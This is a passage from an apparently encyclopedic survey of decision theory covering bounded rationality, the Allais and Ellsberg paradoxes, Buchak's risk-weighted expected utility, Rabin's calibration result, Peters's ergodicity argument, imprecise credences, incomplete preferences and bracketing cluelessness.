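The move to programs also keeps more of the original theory than it may seem to. V is an expected utility, and only the set over which one maximises has changed. What one gives up is the assumption that the best program chooses the best act each time. (When other agents can predict or read a program, choosing programs departs from choosing acts even if computing is free, which became a central issue for decision theorists after 2009.)

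### Whether a criterion has to be within reach

A defender of expected utility may think that agents' limits are no objection to the rule, since she uses it as a criterion for judging choices, not as a procedure for making them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to arithmetic, whose axioms set the standard for children and adults alike, though nobody would teach a child to add by reciting them. Unlike advice, a standard need not suit the abilities of the person it applies to. On this view, Simon, Good, Russell and Subramanian all study how limited agents can best meet a standard that their limits do not change.

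This reply faces an objection from the principle that "ought" implies "can", which means that nobody ought to do what she is unable to do. If the rule specifies what a person rationally ought to choose, and she cannot find the act with the highest expected utility, the principle seems to imply that she is not rationally required to choose it.

The defender can answer that the agent is able to choose the right act, even though she does not know which act it is. Anyone can bet on the right digit of pi, since there are only ten digits and she can name any of them. But in the same sense a beginner can beat a grandmaster, because he is physically able to make every move of some winning game. We do not normally say that he can win, or that he is irrational when he loses. When we judge how well somebody chose, the ability that matters seems to be one she can use on purpose.

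Expected utility theory also faces an internal difficulty, because it allows for ignorance of the weather but not for ignorance of the digit of pi. If the walker has good evidence for a dry day and leaves her umbrella behind, she chose rationally even if it rains, because the rule weighs outcomes by her own credences. A defender of the theory needs a reason for treating the two kinds of ignorance differently. She may say that anyone can learn logical truths by reflection, without observing anything. In practice this is untrue of the remote digit, since an agent can learn tomorrow's weather by waiting a day but might not have time to compute the digit. And when the effort of computing outweighs the prize, someone who computes in order to satisfy the axioms ends up worse off by her own utilities than someone who guesses.

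One can keep the criterion by using it only to identify the act that an agent with the same evidence and desires, but unlimited powers of reasoning, would choose. That is a definite standard, and without something like it one could not say what a simpler procedure approximates. It does not settle whether the person who guessed was irrational, because that depends on how well she used the time and abilities she had. A sensible way of deciding can lead to an act that fails the criterion, a tension that the philosopher David Thorstad calls the problem of rational irrationality in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (2022).

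The principle that "ought" implies "can" concerns what the agent can do, and the sorter cannot replace its own program; only its designer can. Bounded optimality therefore fits the principle less well than it first appears to, even though by definition some program on the machine meets it. The nearest equivalent for a person is slowly changing her habits, when she is not in the middle of a decision and has time to think about how she usually decides. She can be held to a standard for doing this, which is again expected utility, applied to ways of deciding. Under that standard, she will still make some individual choices that an unlimited reasoner would have made differently. How closely any feasible method can follow the ideal is a mathematical question, which researchers have addressed since 1990 with hardness results and resource-rational models of the mind.

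## From 1953: Allais and whether risk itself may count

Simon and Good doubted that real agents could carry out the calculation expected utility theory requires, but the French economist Maurice Allais objected to the choices it prescribes. He thought that prudent people who understood probability could know what the rule recommended and reasonably choose something else. Under the rule, a given chance of a prize adds the same amount to a gamble's value whatever else the gamble might yield. Allais believed that a rational person could also care about features of the gamble as a whole, including whether it guarantees her anything.

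### Two choices

Allais published his best-known example in 1953, with prizes in hundreds of millions of francs. Later writers usually give the prizes in dollars. The first choice is between A and B, and the second is between C and D.

| | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | – |
| B | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| C | – | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| D | 0.10 | – | 0.90 |

Most people choose A and D. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak describes how one such man reasons. In the first choice, he takes the sure million because the chance of five million does not make up for the risk of getting nothing. In the second, he will probably get nothing either way and the chances of winning hardly differ, so he goes for the larger prize.

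No utilities fit this pair of answers. Write u₀, u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of nothing, one million and five million. Someone who prefers A to B and maximises expected utility must have

u₁ > 0.89u₁ + 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀, and so 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀.

If she prefers D to C, she must have

0.10u₅ + 0.90u₀ > 0.11u₁ + 0.89u₀, and so 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀ > 0.11u₁.

The two conclusions contradict each other whatever the shape of her utility curve for money. A and B share a 0.89 chance of a million, and replacing it with a 0.89 chance of nothing turns them into C and D. The contradiction arises because independence does not allow that replacement to reverse a preference.

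Economists now mostly cite the example as experimental evidence that people do not maximise expected utility. In a version with smaller prizes that Kahneman and Tversky ran, 61 per cent of subjects gave the two answers that together violate the rule. But in *The Allais Paradox*, Mongin (2018) went back to the proceedings of the Paris conference of May 1952, where Allais had argued with Savage and the economist Paul Samuelson. Mongin found that hardly anyone there defended the rule as a description of behaviour. Samuelson conceded that it was not empirically valid and defended it as a norm, so Allais did not need to refute it as a description. Allais wrote of "the rational man", and argued that any plausible abstract definition of rationality is too weak to imply the rule, which leaves only the study of how rational people actually choose.

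### Savage changes his mind

During a lunch break at the conference, Allais put two choices of this kind to Savage, who gave answers that violated his own axioms. Savage reported this in *The Foundations of Statistics*. He wrote that he still found those answers attractive but had since corrected an error by picturing the gambles as a lottery with a hundred tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
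|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Savage's own prizes were half these amounts. If one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, his choice of gamble makes no difference in either pair. So he considered only the first eleven tickets, where A is the same as C and B the same as D. He decided he would not give up a sure gift for a ten-in-eleven chance of the larger prize, and switched from D to C. Someone bolder could have followed the same reasoning and switched from A to B.

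Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, defend this as a genuine way of reasoning oneself into consistency. Savage started from what he preferred assuming a low ticket came up and what he preferred assuming a high one did, and combined the two preferences. He did not start from the belief that rationality requires the sure-thing principle and then try to comply. But combining the preferences this way uses the sure-thing principle, so Allais would reject the step. In his view, choosing B over A means giving up a certainty that depends partly on tickets 12 to 100, whereas neither C nor D offers a certainty. Savage's table may lead some people to revise their answers, but it gives no further argument to someone who has studied it and still wants A and D.

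### Putting the regret into the outcome

One can also defend the rule by accepting the usual answers and denying that they break it. Since outcomes include everything the agent cares about, winning nothing after turning down a sure million may well be worse than winning nothing when no prize was guaranteed.

An example from the economist Mark Machina makes this kind of move look right. Suppose you would rather visit Venice than watch a film about it, and rather watch the film than sit at home bored. One lottery gives you the trip on 99 of its 100 tickets and boredom on the last; the other replaces the boredom with the film. Many people would choose the first lottery, because watching the film after nearly winning the trip would make the disappointment worse. Johanna Thoma points out in *Decision Theory* that the original description left out this disappointment, and that once it is included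 the choice breaks no axiom.

In Allais's case the regret may have to be severe. If nothing, one million and five million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, B has an expected utility of 1.09 against 1 for A. To bring B below A, nothing-with-regret would need a utility below −9, which makes the regret nine times as bad as the million is good. If five million has a utility of only 1.2, anything below −1 is enough. Feelings may also be irrelevant. Suppose a drug would erase all memory of the choice, so that nobody could regret it. Someone might still take the sure million because she wants it to be certain that she gets it, not merely to feel certain. A defender of expected utility must then include in the outcome the bare fact that she turned down a certainty.

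If facts like that may go into outcomes, the axioms no longer rule anything out. Expected utility can reproduce any ranking of gambles if we label every outcome with the gamble it came from, give all the outcomes of one gamble the same utility, and give higher utilities to the outcomes of higher-ranked gambles. Even someone who prefers b to a, c to b and a to c no longer has circular preferences if "a when the alternative is b" and "a when the alternative is c" are different outcomes.

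The philosopher John Broome answered this problem in 1991 with what he called rational requirements of indifference. Two descriptions count as different outcomes only if a rational person could prefer one to the other. This restores the axioms' force, but it requires a judgement about which preferences are rational, which treating the rule as a mere consistency condition was supposed to avoid. Whether the Allais answers are rational then depends on whether it is reasonable to mind having turned down a certainty, which the axioms don't settle. Broome sided with Savage. He argued that if rationality is a matter of means and ends, all our reasons for an act come from what it would be like to have done it in each possible state.

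Others accept that any behaviour can be made to fit the theory. Schwarz, a philosopher who wants utility to cover everything an agent ultimately cares about, thinks this is as it should be, since one can always imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave in that way. He sees the theory as a framework for describing agents, which rules out a choice only when we add something about what the agent wants. That position is consistent, but it means giving up the claim that Allais's subjects made a mistake.

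Savage's theorem requires an agent to rank some acts that nobody could perform, and redescription adds more of them. If "nothing, after turning down a sure million" is an outcome, the agent must rank an act that yields it in every state, even if the agent never had a sure million to turn down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists triviality and such preferences over impossible objects as the two standing worries about redescription.

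### Small bets and absurd refusals

Allais's example needs odd probabilities and enormous prizes, but everyday caution also causes trouble for expected utility theory. Buchak contrasts two people who would both rather have $50 than toss a coin for $100 or nothing. Alice needs $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory can represent either of them only with a utility curve that flattens as money increases. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed what such a curve implies if it is the reason people refuse small bets.

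Suppose that someone whose utility curve never steepens turns down an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11, however rich or poor she is. Then the next $11 must be worth less to her than the last $10. Because the curve never steepens, the last $10 is worth at most 10/11 of the last $11. Each successive $11 is therefore worth at most 10/11 of the one before. Call the value of the next $11 one unit. Any gain, however large, is then worth at most 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11 units. The last $11 she already has is worth at least 1.1 units, the $11 before that at least 1.21, and so on, so the last $88 is worth at least about 12.6 units. She must therefore refuse to risk $88 on a coin toss, however much she could win.

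Rabin's own figures have the same pattern. Someone who always turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount. A similar result holds even if she refuses the small bet only below a certain level of wealth. If she turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 whenever she has less than $350,000, then with $340,000 she must turn down an even chance of losing $4,000 or winning $635,670.

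One may conclude that refusing the $10 bet was the mistake. A person of ordinary means has an almost straight utility curve over a range of twenty dollars, so expected utility maximisation tells her to take the bet, and if she is offered many like it, she will probably be glad she did. This answer is tenable, though it means calling a very common attitude irrational. Rabin's result rules out the more comfortable view that diminishing utality already allows for all the caution sensible people show.

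### Risk-weighted expected utility

Allais proposed adjusting a gamble's expected utility for the spread and skewness of its possible utilities. Such adjustments can make a gamble score worse than its worst outcome. If we subtract twice the standard deviation, an even chance of 10 or 0 scores 5 − 10 = −5, which is worse than a certain 0. The rule in Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) never does this. Economists had been developing theories of this kind since the early 1980s, mostly to describe behaviour, but Buchak defended hers as an account of rational choice.

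She starts by rewriting the old rule. List a gamble's outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ. Its expected utility is the utility of the worst outcome plus each further gain in utility multiplied by the probability of getting at least that far. Her change is to pass those probabilities through a risk function r:

REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(pᵢ) · [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)], summed from i = 2 to n,

where pᵢ is the probability of an outcome at least as good as xᵢ. The function r takes values between 0 and 1, never decreases, and satisfies r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A person who avoids risk has a convex r, so gains that come only in the best few cases count for less than their probability.

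With r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for Allais's prizes:

- A scores 1.
- B scores 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901.
- C scores 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121.
- D scores 0.10² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.02.

So A beats B and D beats C, which matches most people's choices. Lowering the chance of winning something from 1 to 0.99 reduces r by 0.0199, while lowering it from 0.11 to 0.10 reduces r by only 0.0021. With this r, a gamble's score is the expected utility of the worse of two independent plays.

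Bob can now have a straight utility curve and still be cautious. Suppose r(½) = 0.45. An even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 scores −100 + 0.45 × 210 = −5.5, so he refuses it. But he will accept an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount above about $1,222, and Rabin's absurd refusals do not follow.

Buchak defends this as rational by arguing that an agent has to judge how much she values various ends and how likely each act is to bring them about, and must also decide how far to trade a secure minimum against the chance of more. She faces that decision when, for example, one act guarantees something fairly good and another may lead to something excellent. Expected utility theory fixes the same answer for everybody, and the long-run argument for averaging does little to support it. Ahmed notes in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that Buchak does not reject maximisers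 of expected utility. She thinks their attitude to risk is one of several that a rational person may have.

Her theory also has a representation theorem, which replaces the sure-thing principle with weaker conditions. One of these applies only to gambles under which the possible events fall in the same order from worst to best. When the conditions hold, we can work out an agent's credences, risk function and utility scale from the agent's preferences, and so distinguish Alice from Bob.

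### Objections to weighting by risk

Samuelson defended independence by pointing out that the possible outcomes of a gamble never occur together. Bread may be worth more with butter, because one eats both, but a prize on tails cannot make a prize on heads worth more. Buchak can agree that a prize is worth the same in any gamble, but in her theory the weight of a chance depends on the rest of the gamble. A guarantee is a feature of the whole gamble, not of any single outcome.

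Pettigrew (2014), in *Buchak on risk and rationality III*, raised a different worry, that the preferences of Buchak's agents do not match their estimates of what the acts are worth. Nobody knows before the coin lands what utility an act will yield, so each person has to estimate it. If we measure an estimate's inaccuracy by its squared error, the estimate with the least expected inaccuracy is the average, so a person who prefers the act with the lower average prefers the one she herself estimates to be worth less. Pettigrew also argued, in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, that redescribing outcomes lets the orthodox theory accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. Buchak rejected both conclusions. The first argument assumes that preferring is a kind of estimating, which a cautious person need not accept. She can agree that the average is the best single guess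 at what a gamble will yield and still mind how far the result may fall below it. The second argument brings back the problems with redescribing outcomes.

A harder objection is that, even if one accepts Buchak's aims, her theory may not achieve them. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, begin from the fact that her rule, unlike expected utility maximisation, gives different answers when one describes a gamble more coarsely. Suppose a gamble offers equal chances of 0, 1 and 2, and r(p) = p². Her rule values it at 5/9. If one groups the two worse outcomes and replaces them with their own risk-weighted value, 1/4, the value of the whole gamble falls to 4/9. Buchak therefore holds that one must apply the theory to final outcomes, described so fully that nothing further could affect their value.

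But winning a million dollars, like any outcome in one of Savage's small worlds, is itself a gamble. Thoma and Weisberg therefore replace each prize with a bell curve of possible lives, centred on the prize's utility. They set the standard deviation at 0.2, a fifth of the utility of a million dollars. Gamble A now scores 0.887 and B 0.900, while D still beats C, so Buchak's agent chooses as an expected utility maximiser would. Changing the exponent in r(p) = p² did not restore the usual answers at that level of background luck. A standard deviation of 0.1 did, with exponents between 2.05 and about 2.9, but then a person has to be all but certain that bad luck will never lower her utility by as much as a million dollars would raise it. Even an exponent of 2 is strong caution, since it means refusing an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299.

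Buchak's defenders could let the agent decide how far ahead to look and treat the million as final. People do think about the choice that way, but it is awkward for a theory whose answers change with the description, since the agent would have to justify stopping there. The same problem affects small bets. Suppose Bob has r(p) = p² and values money linearly, but his future wealth is already uncertain, with a standard deviation of $10,000. Taking the bet on losing $100 or winning $110 raises his expected wealth by $5. It adds so little to the overall spread that the risk weighting subtracts only about 31 cents, so he should accept, as the orthodox theory recommends.

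Thoma pressed a related point in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019), about people who face many gambles over time. Consider an even chance of losing 1 unit of utility or gaining 2, again with r(p) = p². One such bet scores −1 + 0.25 × 3 = −0.25, and two taken together score −0.125, so the agent turns both offers down. Three together score about 0.09 and a hundred about 41.5, against an expected utility of 50. If she judges her choices as parts of a long course of action, she ends up close to an ordinary maximiser. If she judges them one at a time, she refuses each bet and so gives up a package that she herself prefers. (Whether other sequences of choices can exploit such an agent is a further dispute, which took off in 1988.)

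Both objections weaken when the stakes are large compared with everything else uncertain in a person's life. The risk of a dangerous operation will not average out over a hundred other decisions, and Buchak's rule still differs there from expected utility maximisation. But this is a narrower range of cases than the examples that made the rule attractive suggest, because it excludes the caution most people show over modest sums.

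### A bet that grows on average and ruins its players

The physicist Ole Peters has argued, most prominently in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019), that the mistake is to average over possible outcomes at all. If a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails, the average factor is 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. A player who starts with $100 and stakes everything for a hundred rounds has an expected final wealth of about $13,150, while the median result, fifty heads and fifty tails, leaves her with 52 cents. Only about 14 players in a hundred finish ahead, and a few immense fortunes make the average high.

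Physicists call a quantity ergodic if its average across many parallel copies of a system equals its average over time in one copy. Wealth in this game is not ergodic, and Peters concludes that because a person lives through only one history, she should look at how fast her wealth grows over time. For bets that multiply wealth, this means maximising the expected change in its logarithm. In this game the expected change is ½ log 1.5 + ½ log 0.6, or about −0.053 in natural logarithms, so she should decline.

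Daniel Bernoulli's utility function gives the same answer, from the first round on. The example therefore counts against maximising expected *money*, which defenders of expected utility gave up in 1738. Peters would reply that he derived the logarithm from how wealth grows, whereas Bernoulli had to assume something about satisfaction. He would also say that bets which add to wealth instead of multiplying it call for a different function. The derivation does explain why logarithmic utility suits an investor who reinvests everything and wants her wealth to grow.

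It does not explain why everyone should want that. If you have $100 and need $150 by tonight for an operation, staking it all on one toss is sensible, though the growth rate is negative. Bernoulli's prisoner, who did not have enough money to buy his freedom, was in the same position. Expected utility theory can represent both of them through their utilities, but the growth rule ignores what the money is for. Peters's rule does not support Allais either, because a person who maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth is maximising an expected utility, so she obeys independence and cannot choose both A and D.

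## From 1961: Ellsberg, imprecise probabilities and incomplete preferences

Allais told people the probability of every prize, but in 1961 the American decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg left some probabilities out, and many people made choices that no credences could explain. Philosophers and statisticians who thought these choices reasonable began to model belief with a set of probability functions instead of one. Others dropped the assumption that a rational person can rank every pair of outcomes. Both groups kept the weighted average, but an act can then have several averages, so the agent needs a further rule to choose.

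### The urn

An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and the bets pay as follows.

| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | $100 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet on black | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| Bet on red or yellow | $100 | 0 | $100 |
| Bet on black or yellow | 0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. Both times they choose the bet whose chances they know, which are 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for black or yellow.

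Suppose someone with these preferences has a credence for each colour and maximises expected utility. Her first preference implies P(red) > P(black). Her second implies P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and so P(black) > P(red). No probability function satisfies both. Changing the shape of her utility curve cannot remove the contradiction, because there are only two prizes. Buchak's risk function, which accommodated the Allais choices, leads to the same contradiction because it never gives a higher probability a lower weight.

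The choices break Savage's sure-thing principle. Within each pair, the two bets pay the same if the ball is yellow, so only red and black should matter, and on those colours the second pair is identical to the first. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) accepted that one can infer no probabilities from such behaviour, but called it deliberate and orderly. He proposed a rule that fits the behaviour by taking a weighted average of an act's expected utility on the agent's best guess and its expected utility in the worst case she takes seriously. If she guesses 30 balls of each colour and weights the two equally, the bet on red is worth $33.33 and the bet on black $16.67, while the bet on black or yellow is worth $66.67 and the bet on red or yellow $50.

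### Belief as a set of probabilities

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives a stranger example. A man on the street takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How confident should you be that the next object is toothpaste? Isaac Levi, James Joyce and other philosophers hold that any exact number would be arbitrary in cases like this, because there is too little evidence to support one. Thinking faster would not solve this problem, although it would let you calculate the digit of pi.

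Imprecise credences represent a person's uncertainty as the set of all probability functions that the evidence leaves open. For Ellsberg's urn, every function in the set assigns red a probability of 1/3, but the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3 across the set. An act has an expected utility under each function, so it has a range of expected utilities.

Three rules for choosing are prominent, and a single decision can separate them. Suppose the agent's credence in rain runs from 0.2 to 0.8.

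| Act | Utility if rain | Utility if dry | Expected utility across the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on rain | 10 | 0 | 2 to 8 |
| Bet on dry weather | 0 | 10 | 2 to 8 |
| Take 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Take 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

- The worst-case rule compares the lowest expected utility of each act. Each bet scores 2, so the agent must take 4.
- Levi's rule permits any act that is best on some function in the set. One of the bets is always worth at least 5, so taking 4 is never best, and the agent must bet one way or the other.
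- Maximality rejects an act only if some alternative is better on every function. Taking 3 is out, because taking 4 always beats it. Taking 4 is permitted, since each bet is worth less than 4 on some function.

Maximality permits taking the safe 4, but Levi's rule forbids it because, under every probability function in the set, some bet has a higher expected utility than the 4. No single bet does so under all of them, however, so the agent's beliefs do not favour either bet over the 4, which is a fair reason to let her take it.

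The rules also violate different axioms. The worst-case rule satisfies completeness, because it ranks all acts, but it violates independence, which requires a mixture of two equally good gambles to be exactly as good as either. Each bet scores 2, but tossing a fair coin to decide which bet to place scores 5, because the agent's expected utility is then 5 on every probability function in the set. When there are only two acts to compare, the other two rules agree with each other, and they satisfy independence but violate completeness.

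Of the three, only the worst-case rule requires the usual answers to Ellsberg's urn. By that rule the bet on red is worth $33.33 and the bet on black nothing, while black or yellow is worth $66.67 and red or yellow $33.33. The other two rules allow the usual answers but also allow the opposite ones. (Levi added further conditions for choosing among the permitted acts, which depend on the agent's values.)

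### Elga's two bets

Elga argued that no rule for imprecise credences is acceptable. He imagines an agent who cares only about money and values each dollar equally. She knows that she will get two offers, one immediately after the other, and will learn nothing about the weather in between.

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

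Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so Elga thinks it irrational to refuse both. An agent with a precise credence never refuses both, because she accepts A if her credence in rain is below 0.6 and B if it is above 0.4, and every number meets at least one of these conditions. But if her credence ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected gain from A alone ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and the gain from B alone from −$7.50 to $10. Levi's rule and maximality then allow her to refuse A and then B, and so miss the guaranteed $5.

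Levi had accepted this consequence. Elga found it absurd but admitted that he had no further argument against it, and he concentrated on attempts to avoid it. In one, the agent uses the midpoint of her range, 0.45. She would then value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45, but evidence too thin for an exact credence doesn't seem to justify so exact a price. In another, refusing A narrows her credence to between 0.6 and 0.8, so that she accepts B, but by the same reasoning putting on a raincoat would make her more confident of rain.

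She might instead plan to accept B if she refuses A, or treat the two refusals as a single irrational sequence. Elga replies by comparing two situations in which an agent called Sally considers B, one where she has just refused A and one where she was never offered it. Her beliefs and the money at stake are the same in both, and she cares only about money, so Elga concludes that rationality cannot require her to accept B in only one of them. His argument assumes that past choices do not affect what it is rational to do now, which defenders of planning deny.

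The argument fails against the worst-case rule. Elga wrote that this rule could also lead an agent to refuse both bets, but he overlooked the agent's ability to predict her own later choice. *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* (Mahtani 2016) sets out the calculation.

| | Worst case if she accepts B | Worst case if she refuses B |
|---|---|---|
| She has accepted A | $5 | −$5 |
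| She has refused A | −$7.50 | 0 |

She will accept B if she has accepted A, and refuse B if she has refused A. Her choice about A is therefore between a certain $5 and nothing, so she accepts. Several philosophers made this kind of reply, including Jake Chandler in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* and Bradley and Steele (2014) in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*. Bradley and Steele argued that Elga's assumptions were too strong. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) conceded the point about the worst-case rule, but noted that the rule sometimes makes an agent pay to avoid relevant information.

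Suppose the same agent, whose credence in rain runs from 0.1 to 0.8, can take a bet on a fair coin that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. The bet is worth $2.50 to her. A friend who has seen both the coin and the weather offers to tell her whether the sentence "The coin landed heads if and only if it is raining" is true. If it is true, her credence in heads becomes her credence in rain, and the bet's lowest expected value is −$7.50. If it is false, her credence in heads runs from 0.2 to 0.9, and the lowest expected value is −$5. She will refuse the bet in either case, so she would pay up to $2.50 beforehand not to be told. A maximiser of expected utility never has a reason to do this, because she expects to choose at least as well with free information as without it.

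Mahtani herself objects to the assumption that the agent can predict her choices. People whose credence seems imprecise typically bet on a whim, and might accept a bet and then refuse it five minutes later with no new evidence. If that instability is a mark of imprecise credence, the agent cannot predict what she will do about B, so she cannot begin the calculation in the table. This is a strong objection to the worst-case rule as a description of ordinary people, but a weaker one to the rule as a standard, because an agent who reliably met the standard could predict her own choices. Anyone who defends the rule as a standard must still answer Elga's complaint about exactness. Under the rule, the agent will pay at most $10 for the $100 rain ticket, and will ask for at least $80 to issue one, which would oblige her to pay the holder $100 if it rains. Both prices are exact, although the gap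 between them preserves some of the original indecision.

### Options that a person cannot rank

Completeness can also fail because of what a person values. Suppose someone must choose between playing in an orchestra and practising law. She knows both lives well and prefers neither. She would prefer the orchestra with an extra $1,000 to the orchestra without it, so if she were indifferent between the orchestra and law, she would also prefer the orchestra with the extra $1,000 to law. If she still has no preference between those two, as is often the case, then she was not indifferent between the original options, and her preferences are incomplete.

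A defender of completeness can reply that the person choosing between the jobs has a preference but does not know it. That is plausible if she has tried neither life, but harder to believe if she knows both. Because completeness is a condition on preferences, the defender needs some evidence that the hidden preference exists. Others think it is vague which job she prefers. Neither reply gives her a utility function she can use to decide.

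Much of expected utility theory survives without completeness. In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann kept the other axioms for lotteries, in a suitable form, and showed that there is still a utility function such that, if the agent prefers one lottery to another, the first has the higher expected utility. A higher expected utility no longer implies a preference, because the function also ranks lotteries between which she has no preference. But if she maximises it, she will never choose a lottery when she prefers an available alternative.

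Later theorists avoided those extra rankings by using a set of utility functions. The agent prefers one lottery to another when the first has higher expected utility on every function in the set. Two functions are enough to represent the musician's preferences.

| | Orchestra | Orchestra with bonus | Law | Law with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First utility function | 10 | 10.5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Second utility function | 6 | 6.5 | 10 | 10.5 |

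The functions agree about the bonus and disagree about the careers. Both are needed to describe her, so an instruction to maximise expected utility does not tell her which job to take. It does still tell her not to turn down the bonus when the job is the same. Levi's rule and maximality carry over to utilities, and the same disagreement returns. If a teaching job scores 7 on both functions, maximality permits it, but Levi's rule does not, because some other job is better on each function. (Whether clever offers can exploit someone with gaps in her preferences belongs to the later dispute about money pumps.)

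### A bonus in a closed envelope

In 2010 the philosopher Caspar Hare described a case, now known as opaque sweetening, in which incomplete preferences seem to support conflicting choices. In the musician's version, a fair coin toss determines which of two envelopes gets the orchestra contract and which gets the law contract. Someone then adds the $1,000 bonus to the left envelope. The musician must choose an envelope without knowing how the coin landed.

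| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left envelope | orchestra with bonus | law with bonus |
| Right envelope | law | orchestra |

Hare concluded that she should take the left one because each envelope gives her an even chance of each job and the left one adds the bonus. The left envelope also has the higher expected utility on both utility functions in the set, at ½ × 10.5 + ½ × 6.5 = 8.5, against 8 for the right.

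His opponents compare the envelopes under each result of the coin toss. If the coin landed heads, she has no preference between law and the orchestra with the bonus. If it landed tails, she has no preference between the orchestra and law with the bonus. She therefore knows that she would not prefer the left envelope if she could see inside both. His opponents deny that rationality requires a preference that she knows better information would remove.

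The sure-thing principle does not settle this, because it derives a preference between acts from preferences in the separate states, and she has no preference in either state. Hare's opponents have to accept that the link between the two envelopes' contents matters. If the coin had put the same job in both, she would clearly prefer the left one whatever the result, though each envelope considered alone would offer the same chances as before. Hare's opponents also cannot use the set of utility functions as it stands. The right envelope ranks higher only if one applies the second function when the coin lands heads and the first when it lands tails, which violates Savage's requirement that outcomes have the same ranking in every state.

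Anyone who sides with Hare must accept that her preference will vanish as soon as she opens the envelopes. That seems the smaller problem, because her better-informed self would not prefer the right envelope either, and so gives her no reason to forgo the bonus.

### Setting aside what one is clueless about

Imprecise credences create a serious problem for people who want to do as much good as possible. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a donor who can either buy malaria nets or grant a wish to a critically ill child. The nets seem far better, but saving lives may also affect population growth and resources for centuries, and nobody knows how. In the paper's stylised version, the nets are worth 10 to one child and the wish is worth 1 to another. For future people, the outcome is worth −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. The probability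 of running out is 0.3 if the donor grants the wish, and anything from 0.3 to 0.8 if she buys nets. Granting the wish therefore has an expected value of 6, and buying nets anything from −60 to 15. Neither option is better on every probability function, so maximality permits both, and the donor is clueless about which is better.

Kollin and colleagues propose to set aside, or bracket, the effects about which she is clueless. (Economists also use "bracketing" for dividing one's choices into groups to save effort, which is a different idea.) They define two ways of doing it:

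- Bottom-up bracketing drops each beneficiary for whom neither option is determinately at least as good, then adds up the value for the rest.
- Top-down bracketing looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom the total does give a determinate comparison. One option ranks above another if it is at least as good for all these groups and better for one.

Under both methods, the agent drops the future people and chooses the nets, 10 against 1. But bottom-up bracketing can lead the agent to choose an option that is certain to do less good. Suppose one act gives Ann 1 and gives 10 to either Ben or Cal, depending on an event about which the agent knows nothing. The other act gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of the two men the first act would leave out. The second act always does more good, 20 against 11. But it is unclear which act is better for Ben or for Cal considered separately,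 so under bottom-up bracketing the agent drops both men and picks the first act because it is better for Ann. Under top-down bracketing, the agent considers all three people together and picks the second. Kollin and colleagues prefer top-down bracketing, having proved that it never overturns a determinate comparison of the total.

Both methods can rank options in a circle. In their example the agent again knows nothing about whether an event E will occur.

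| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 if E | Person 2 if not E |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| b | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| c | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Person 2 drops out of the comparisons between a and b and between b and c, so a ranks above b and b ranks above c. But whether or not E occurs, person 2 gains more from having c instead of a than person 1 loses, so c ranks above a. Kollin and colleagues treat these rankings as advice about pairs of options rather than as a scale of goodness. For a series of choices, they first exclude any plan that the agent should abandon according to the unbracketed comparison, and they argue that this prevents her from losing anything through the cycle.

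The formal results assume a finite number of beneficiaries whose values add up, and they depend on how the beneficiaries are divided. If the child saved from malaria and the future people count as a single beneficiary, the comparison for that beneficiary is unclear. That leaves only the child with the wish, and both methods then recommend granting the wish. Kollin and colleagues rule out this grouping by asking for a fine division, into short episodes of people's lives or regions of space and time. But a donor would still need a reason to trust one fine division over another that gives a different answer.

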